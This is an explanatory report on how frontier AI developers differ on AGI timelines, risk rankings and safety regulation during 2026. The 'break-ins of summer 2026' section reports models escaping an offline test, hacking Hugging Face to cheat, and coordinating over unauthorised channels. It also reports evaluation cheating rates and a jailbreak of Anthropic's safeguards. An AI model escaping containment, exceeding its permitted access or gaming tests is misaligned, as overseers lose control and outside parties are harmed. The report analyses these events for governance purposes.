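# How frontier AI developers differ on the urgency and priorities of AI safety governance

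## The companies, the people and the events behind the debate

A frontier developer trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI), but China has several strong rivals and France has one, Mistral. During 2026 their leaders argued in public about AI safety governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company rules intended to prevent AI from doing serious harm. They disagree about how soon AI will match or exceed people, which dangers deserve attention first, and how much power governments should have over what the companies build.

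AI companies differ commercially in whether they release their models' weights, and this difference matters throughout the dispute. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they contain the model's abilities. Some companies keep their models closed, holding the weights on computers they control and selling access. When a company instead releases open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the company cannot take it back.

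### Who builds frontier models

Anthropic, which Dario Amodei co-founded and leads as chief executive, sells the closed Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, exists to hold the company to that purpose.

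OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and sells mainly closed models. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. In *Built to benefit everyone*, an account of the company's 2025 restructuring, board chair Taylor valued the foundation's stake in the for-profit company at about $130 billion. The restructuring left Microsoft with a 27 percent stake and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to Fortune (2025).

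Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI unit, makes the closed Gemini models and a smaller open-weight family, Gemma. Demis Hassabis was its chief executive when he published a policy proposal on 14 July 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he gave up that title on 5 August to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president under Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. Hassabis therefore no longer managed the lab when he made his later statements.

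Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010, is now chief executive of Microsoft AI (Gizmodo, *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*). Satya Nadella runs Microsoft as a whole. The company builds its own models, sells Anthropic's through its cloud service and owns more than a quarter of OpenAI. Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, became known in the field for Llama, a family of open-weight models. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. It sells access to its newest models without releasing their weights.

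The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have released many of their strongest models with open weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the frontier in July 2026. Mistral publishes the weights of some models and sells others as closed models. Nvidia designs the chips on which most of these companies train their models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, campaigns for open models, and every additional company that can train or run a model is a possible Nvidia customer.

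### Pace, danger and policy

Arguments about AI safety tend to conflate three questions, each with its own vocabulary: how fast AI is advancing, how dangerous that is, and what governments should do about it.

When discussing the pace of progress, most of the companies refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though their definitions differ. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" for AI that is more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields and can run as many copies that work on their own. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up, and eventually carrying out, the development of better AI systems. Companies that expect this usually expect other advances in AI to come sooner.

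The debate about AI's dangers involves an important distinction between misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alignment is the work of making a model act as its developers and users intend, and a misaligned model can do harm even when nobody wants it to.

The mildest policy proposal is a transparency law, which makes developers publish their safety plans and report incidents but sets no test that a model must pass. Pre-release testing means someone outside the company examines a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. Blocking power is the legal authority to stop or reverse a release, and pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models without halting it. Americans also debate preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws on the same subject.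 Two government bodies appear throughout this report: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Most developers also have a safety framework, their own published rules for what they do when a model develops dangerous abilities.

Amodei and Hassabis agree that powerful AI may arrive soon but differ on how to regulate it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if present trends hold for only another year or two. Hassabis wrote in August that AGI feels "close at hand", in a message reprinted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Amodei wants a law now that would require outside testing and let the government block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an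 aircraft. In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The body's reviews would start as voluntary and might later become binding. Both men want outsiders to test models before release, but they differ over whether the law should require it from the start.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it had decided not to put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program,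 for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all the flaws without human steering and could often turn a flaw into a working attack.

Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to repair what they could before attackers had equally powerful tools.

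This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and a reputation for dangerous ability can help sales. Still, the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had patched the flaws Anthropic described, which is hard to explain if the abilities were mostly marketing. OpenAI also caught up quickly. In late June it reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that its new model matched Mythos Preview on one test of attack-writing while producing about a third as much output.

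Amodei treats Mythos Preview as the clearest sign that AI has become important to national strategy, and he cites it in arguing for binding rules. But a model that finds flaws also helps people fix them. Huang relied on this point in July when he argued that open models give cyber defenders more to work with. The episode is strong evidence of what models can do, but it is weaker evidence about who should have access to them.

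### Washington's interventions

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary pre-release testing and ruled out compulsory licensing. By the end of June, his administration had restricted models from two companies.

The first case began on 9 June, when Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 was for trusted security partners and had fewer. Three days later, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

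The order stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other testers had found a workaround that opened up the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique narrow and the resulting findings minor.

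According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's later tests found that many less capable models, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The tests are some evidence, but both they and the account of CAISI's opinion come from the company under restriction. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

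Two days before the order, Amodei had called for a law giving government this kind of power. Anthropic's complaint was therefore about procedure. It accepts that government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants it to do so under a statute, through a fair and open process based on technical facts. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the affair on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering".

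Whereas Anthropic had received an order, OpenAI received a request from two White House offices to limit GPT-5.6 before launch. It was the first such advance request to an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI said it had shared the participants' names with the government, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear each customer first. OpenAI complied but said publicly that the arrangement should not become the long-term default.

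CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI set the general release for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had already objected that the restrictions departed from the president's own strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Two companies had kept finished models from most customers until officials were satisfied, although the policy formally required no clearance.

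### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that they had reached the internet from an environment built to keep them offline, and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributed most of the activity to a research model that the company had never meant to release. The models were running with reduced safeguards and communicated with one another through channels OpenAI had not authorised. No human had directed the intrusion. Hugging Face had announced a breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until four days later.

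Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, and a search of roughly 481 million records turned up nothing else as severe. The circumstances differed from OpenAI's. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet, although the instructions described a simulation without internet access. In each incident, Claude models worked alone and did not try to coordinate.

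Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, but has since withdrawn that reading. In its September assessment, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue the task and had been reckless about possible harm. Claude Mythos 5 kept going despite clear signs that the systems it was attacking were real, while another model stopped once it realised this. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company's account is easier to believe because the correction is less flattering to it, and it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published their own findings on OpenAI's incident in August.

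Government testers had seen milder versions of the same behaviour. AISI, which does not sell models, said in July that every model it tested sometimes cheated on its cyber evaluations, meaning that it took a step that was out of scope or against the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

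OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot", and both companies now cite the break-ins as a reason for pacing. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, drew the same conclusion and urged the companies to negotiate a common pace. A more modest reading is also possible. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, told PBS that the problem is increasingly how to govern what authority AI agents have and which of their actions need approval. Anthropic itself thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and that properly isolated tests would have prevented its incidents. On that view, the first remedy is better containment, and the case for slowing down depends on whether containment can keep up with more capable models.

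### Why the companies' views count, and why to discount them

Much of the evidence above concerns models that nobody outside the companies could use. The public knows about OpenAI's research model because OpenAI described it. The companies also employ many of the people who understand these systems best. In July, more than 1,200 staff of frontier developers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow development. Governments rely on this expertise even when they check the companies' work. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington during the review of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised government evaluators staff and computing power. Money also gives the companies influence, and Anthropic says it will put substantial funds behind its legislative proposals.

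The same money is the main reason for suspicion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, days after investors had valued it at $965 billion. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially soon afterwards, according to Fortune (2026), and SpaceX had filed in late May, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Companies seeking this much capital benefit when the public believes their models are extraordinarily powerful, lose when a regulator takes a model off the market, and may gain from a rule that burdens a rival more. Sellers of closed models compete with open weights that anyone can download for free, and Nvidia would lose sales under the tighter chip controls that Amodei wants.

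These interests do not make any particular claim false, and they do not all push companies in the same direction. Disclosing that its models have hacked outsiders is unlikely to help a company attract investors, though concealing it and being found out would have been worse. Amodei concedes the general point about companies, including his own. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and he wants checks on both.

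## When each developer expects AI to match or exceed people

In late 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all expected AI to match or overtake people at intellectual work within a few years. Their dates are hard to compare because each man was forecasting something different. Amodei's "powerful AI" would outperform Nobel laureates in most fields. Hassabis's AGI would have every cognitive ability of the human brain, while OpenAI defines AGI by the economic value of the work it can do.

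### The forecasts and their definitions

In February 2025, in a statement that criticised the Paris AI summit for lacking urgency, Anthropic forecast AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" "[p]ossibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". Because the forecast presents the earlier dates only as possibilities, Anthropic would find a miss hard to explain only if such AI had not arrived by 2030.

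Amodei has kept roughly to this view. When the moderator at Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked him on 20 January 2026 whether he stood by it, he said he didn't think it would turn out to be far off, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). He could easily see the process taking a few years, but found it very hard to see it taking longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published the same month, he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. By June he thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling trends lasted another year or two, which points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The far end of his short-range forecast had moved about six months later over sixteen months.

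Under Amodei's definition, powerful AI must be able to use a computer as a remote employee would and work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its developer must be able to run millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. But it needs no body, and it may still be worse than people in some fields. Amodei does not always keep to this definition. At Davos he also made the bolder forecast of AI that is "better than humans at everything" in one to two years or a little longer.

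Hassabis gives a later date for a broader achievement. In 2025 he estimated a 50 percent chance that a system with all human cognitive capabilities would exist by the end of the decade. When Minton Beddoes reminded him of that figure at Davos, he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline" and added that his idea of AGI includes working robots. On 14 July 2026 he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". That could still mean 2029 or 2030, so the change may be mostly in tone. But "probably" is stronger than even odds, and his August remark that AGI feels close at hand also suggests more confidence.

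Altman's statements are the hardest to turn into a date. Fortune reported that in late 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no extraordinarily capable models that do things people cannot. In early 2026 he suggested that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. By August he estimated that OpenAI would declare internally by December 2026 that it had achieved AGI, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026).

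When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

OpenAI's definition of AGI makes it hard to check whether a system qualifies. Aivora AI's blog post *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* says OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition and still fall far short of people at some of this work, and the definition does not list the work that counts. According to the same post, Altman told Forbes in 2026 that OpenAI had basically built AGI or was very close. Microsoft's Nadella disagreed, saying AGI was not anywhere near. Altman then explained that he had meant the remark spiritually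 rather than literally.

Altman has also been inconsistent about the "singularity", the point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. In July he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Fortune (2026), but on 6 December he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). A few days earlier he had said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He plainly expects dramatic change soon, but it is hard to see what would prove him wrong.

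Leaders of other developers have generally said less about what they mean. Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026 or 2027, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. Suleyman told the Financial Times in February that AI would perform most professional tasks at a human level within 12 to 18 months, which is hard to reconcile with Nadella's view. Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, was "now in sight", but he gave no date. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI a certainty in September 2025 and said the eventual goal was superintelligence, also without giving a date.

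### Scaling laws and longer tasks

The case for short timelines begins with scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers train them with more computing power. Amodei argues that more than a decade of evidence now supports this pattern. He points out that by June 2026 models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, whereas four years earlier they struggled to write one coherent line. If the pattern continues, he expects models' general cognitive ability to keep growing exponentially.

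METR, the organisation investigating Anthropic's break-ins, measures AI progress by how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. Its main figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, reviews the results. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours. The time it took for task length to double had fallen from about seven months to about four. If the trend holds, models could handle tasks in 2026 that take a skilled person days, and tasks in 2027 that take weeks.

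This is good evidence of rapid progress, but it covers only part of what the forecasts predict. Succeeding half the time is not enough for work that nobody checks, although METR finds the same trend at 80 percent reliability. The newest models are also near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. And no scaling law shows what point on the curve would match a Nobel laureate's ability. Amodei is confident partly because he also expects AI to speed up its own development.

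### Recursive self-improvement

At Davos, Amodei described a cycle in which developers make models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to build the next generation faster. He guessed that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish.

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code, its coding agent, came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos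 Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Building a better model also requires experiments. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison with earlier models and with people is more informative, and it shows a very large improvement in less than a year.

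That exercise has a fixed goal. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a more open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and let them design their own experiments. It scored them by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

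The evidence is weakest on research judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice had room for improvement. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Models are getting better at this kind of decision, but the test is no evidence that they match good researchers.

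OpenAI aimed to have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, Tech Newsday reported. In August its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra, then unreleased, was the intern-level assistant. On 29 September Altman announced that OpenAI had reached the intern-level goal a few weeks earlier (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at the company, said its models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help and had helped to solve more than 100 maths problems that had been open for decades.

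Completing a third of the tasks is a reasonable standard for an intern, whose work somebody else checks. It falls far short of what an autonomous researcher would need to do, and OpenAI has given itself about 18 months to reach that level. AI is also beginning to help train new models. According to Fried, Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

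Neither company claims that AI already develops its own successors without people. OpenAI wrote that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely because no ability it can measure has levelled off yet. In the second, people still choose research directions and judge results while AI does most of the rest, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks its evidence points towards this future. In the third, models design and train their successors, and progress depends only on computing power and how efficiently they use it.

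OpenAI and Anthropic are also uneasy about recursive self-improvement. In December 2025, OpenAI described it as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). A year later, Altman said his confidence in starting the full process without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). Anthropic worries that the rare faults in today's models could compound as each model builds the next.

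### What could hold progress back

Anthropic acknowledges the objection that people still choose which problems to pursue, and that this may be the work that matters most. It offers two replies. The first is that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's frontier models, come years apart, and most progress between them consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. The second is that judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The first reply is convincing about speed, but research that depends on people for its direction is not yet fully self-improving. The second is a guess, though the rise from 51 to 64 percent gives it some support.

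Speed has its own limits. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes how the slow parts of a process hold back the whole. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest continues at its old speed, then the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose AI makes 90 percent of the work of building a model 50 times faster, and people do the remaining 10 percent at the same speed as before. The whole process becomes about 8.5 times faster (1 / (0.10 + 0.018)). Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 10 times faster unless it took over some of the remaining work. Anthropic has already run into this problem, as Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

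At Davos, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than experimental science, partly because people can verify the output. A chemist may have to make and test a new compound to learn whether a prediction was right, which takes longer. He also thinks that coming up with a question or a theory is much harder than solving an existing problem, and that current systems may lack one or two ingredients needed to come up with them. He can see AI self-improvement working in coding and mathematics, but does not know whether it can run without people in messier fields. Where it depends on robots or other hardware, that hardware may limit its speed.

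Amodei accepts some of this. He told the same audience that AI cannot speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and training time. Anthropic adds that the supply of energy or computing power could become the limit. The two men therefore agree on much of the mechanism, but Hassabis is less sure that success in code and mathematics will carry over quickly to the rest of science, and his definition of AGI requires that it does.

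### Amodei's 2025 forecast, tested in December 2026

By December 2026, AI had done mathematics that was "Nobel-level" by almost any definition. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He and Claude found the proof together, with Alpöge guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end.

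The record in the natural sciences is more modest. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a task usually left to specialised biology models. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News. This result is useful to biologists, but it does not place the models above Nobel laureates in biology. People also still had to run the tests that Hassabis sees as a constraint.

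The models also fall short of the independence in Amodei's definition, which calls for AI that can work alone for days or weeks. In September, OpenAI's models still failed most day-long research tasks when working without help. Amodei's January guess about software engineers, which runs until January 2027, has come true for most of the coding at Anthropic but not clearly for the whole job. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers still chose the goals and reviewed the results.

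Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, had not arrived by early December 2026, but the forecast covers another year, and "possibly" looks like a fair word. In March 2025, a month after Anthropic published the forecast, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage software tasks of only about an hour and a half. Anyone who dismissed the forecast then would have been badly wrong about mathematics and largely wrong about programming.

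### Four forecasts on one scale

Comparing forecasts fairly requires a shared milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a fairly precise one, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the institute's April and May 2026 poll, the median forecast, assuming the milestone arrives this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction.

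The developers' forecasts need some adjustment to fit this milestone. Powerful AI would exceed the required standard in most fields but might miss it in a few occupations, so it seems reasonable to allow up to a year for those to catch up. Hassabis's AGI is harder to reach than the milestone because it includes working robots and the ability to invent theories, so his even odds for AGI by 2030 imply at least even odds for the milestone by then. OpenAI's most specific date is its target for an autonomous AI researcher. Because the milestone covers every occupation of that kind, it should not come before that date.

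| Forecast | What it refers to | Original date | Date for the shared milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling continues | Mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
| OpenAI's research target | Autonomous AI researcher | March 2028 | March 2028 at the earliest |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 50 percent by the end of the decade | At least 50 percent by 2030 |
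| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The shared milestone | Median of 2047 | Median of 2047 |

These conversions are rough, and they mix a conditional forecast, a company target and two probability estimates. The developers' dates fall within about three years of one another, while the superforecasters' median is about 17 years later than Hassabis's date. Fairly large changes to the conversions would not alter that pattern. Brockman's claim that AGI has already arrived and Hassabis's view that it is still years away also conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's definition is much easier to meet.

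Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait than the developers do, falls in between. In a debate on 27 November 2026, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. If that estimate includes physical work, Erdil's date for the institute's milestone would be somewhat earlier.

The word "every" probably explains some of the gap between the developers and the outsiders. The institute's milestone is delayed if AI falls short in even one occupation, whereas Amodei's and OpenAI's require AI to succeed only in most fields or most work. The panel also answered before the release of Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and might answer differently now. The developers see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders do not, but they are also raising money based on what they expect to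 build. I don't expect these differences alone to make either group's view free of error.

The largest disagreement is about whether automated research will keep accelerating or hit a bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law describes, where the steps that can't be sped up limit overall progress. People who expect AI research to be fully automated soon predict a date in the next few years, while those who expect experiments, hardware and human review to slow it down can reasonably add a decade or more. Erdil's median reflects the second view, but Erdil also gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid form of recursive self-improvement, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

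## Which dangers each developer puts first

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worry that AI will help people attack computer systems or build weapons capable of mass killing, and that people will lose control of AI. They differ on which of these dangers matters most and which others to include. Microsoft's first concern is keeping AI under human control, while Meta's is that only a few organisations will control it.

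| Developer | Hacking and weapons | Control of AI | Other concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyberattacks now, biological weapons perhaps soon | Loss of control and automated AI research, perhaps not far behind | Job loss, state repression, democracies losing their lead |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Loss of control; recursive self-improvement may matter most | Private companies deciding the pace of AI alone |
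| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks now, nuclear and biological threats perhaps soon | Self-improving agents, on the horizon | New economic models, as an open question |
| Microsoft | Threats to national security and large-scale public safety | The first priority | Treating models as persons |
| Meta | Each company's own responsibility | Each company's own responsibility | A few companies and governments controlling AI |

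### Why the rankings differ

Amodei orders the dangers roughly by when he expects them. He puts cyberattacks first because Claude Mythos Preview has already shown what a model can do. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, and serious loss of control soon after that. A ranking by severity might be different, since he says biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the worst attacks could do far more damage.

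Anthropic wants a law that covers only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought the dangers were still too vague for good rules, so Anthropic later backed transparency laws. He had learned from the company's voluntary safety policy that, with a fixed list, requirements that matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort while some of the biggest dangers are left out. Because a law is harder to amend than a company policy, he wants it to target dangers that are now clear.

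OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law released on 2 June, lists similar dangers but with a different emphasis. OpenAI calls recursive self-improvement "potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade". It expects self-improvement to intensify competition between companies and between countries, and it says people may not remain able to understand and guide the process. Governments have little idea how far it has gone. The high ranking follows from these premises, because faster AI research would bring every other danger closer and leave regulators less time to react. Anthropic includes automated research for much the same reason, so the two companies are closer on this than their rankings suggest.

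Nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, which is a weakness in both lists. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, Khan (2026) identifies this weakness in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic's checks, for example, missed the problem behind its summer break-ins. These two dangers therefore only partly meet Amodei's standard, because they are more clearly defined than they were but the tests for them are poor.

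The proposed remedies are also thin. For biological weapons, Anthropic proposes screening the companies that make synthetic genes, early warning systems and stocks of protective equipment. For loss of control, it offers little beyond the general aim of being able to detect and shut down a rogue system, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI wants CAISI to urgently develop measurements of self-improvement. Khan objects that a duty to monitor something nobody can define binds no one until the measurement exists. This is a fair criticism of the blueprint as a safeguard, but also a good reason to start developing the measurements. More awkwardly for OpenAI, it aims to have an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, less than two years after it gave self-improvement this ranking.

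Hassabis also ranks dangers by when he expects them. In his July essay, he wrote that cyber threats were already present, that nuclear and biological ones might soon emerge, and that control of self-improving agents was "on the horizon". A week later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which made the control problem look closer than he had suggested, although the agents involved were not improving themselves. Hassabis had not put off the whole problem, since the tests he proposed would already check for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. He also expects dangers that nobody has identified yet, which is a reason to keep updating the tests and not to trust any ranking too much.

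Zuckerberg argues that companies already have good reasons to make their models safe, including "significant liability" for harm (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). If he is right, the main remaining danger is that a few companies and governments will control AI, which is part of his case for wide access. But liability works best for harms that a company can foresee and afford to pay for, and no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. The fear of lawsuits also doesn't help much with a problem the company hasn't noticed, as with OpenAI in the first days after the Hugging Face break-in.

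Other leaders share some of Meta's concern about concentrated power. Nadella wrote that the effort to make AI safe "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", and Amodei wants checks on companies as well as governments. Neither treats this concern as a reason to leave safety to each company. Musk is closer to Amodei than to Zuckerberg. He says he has long warned about AI, and he reposted Amodei's September essay on slowing down with the comment "Dario is right."

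### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

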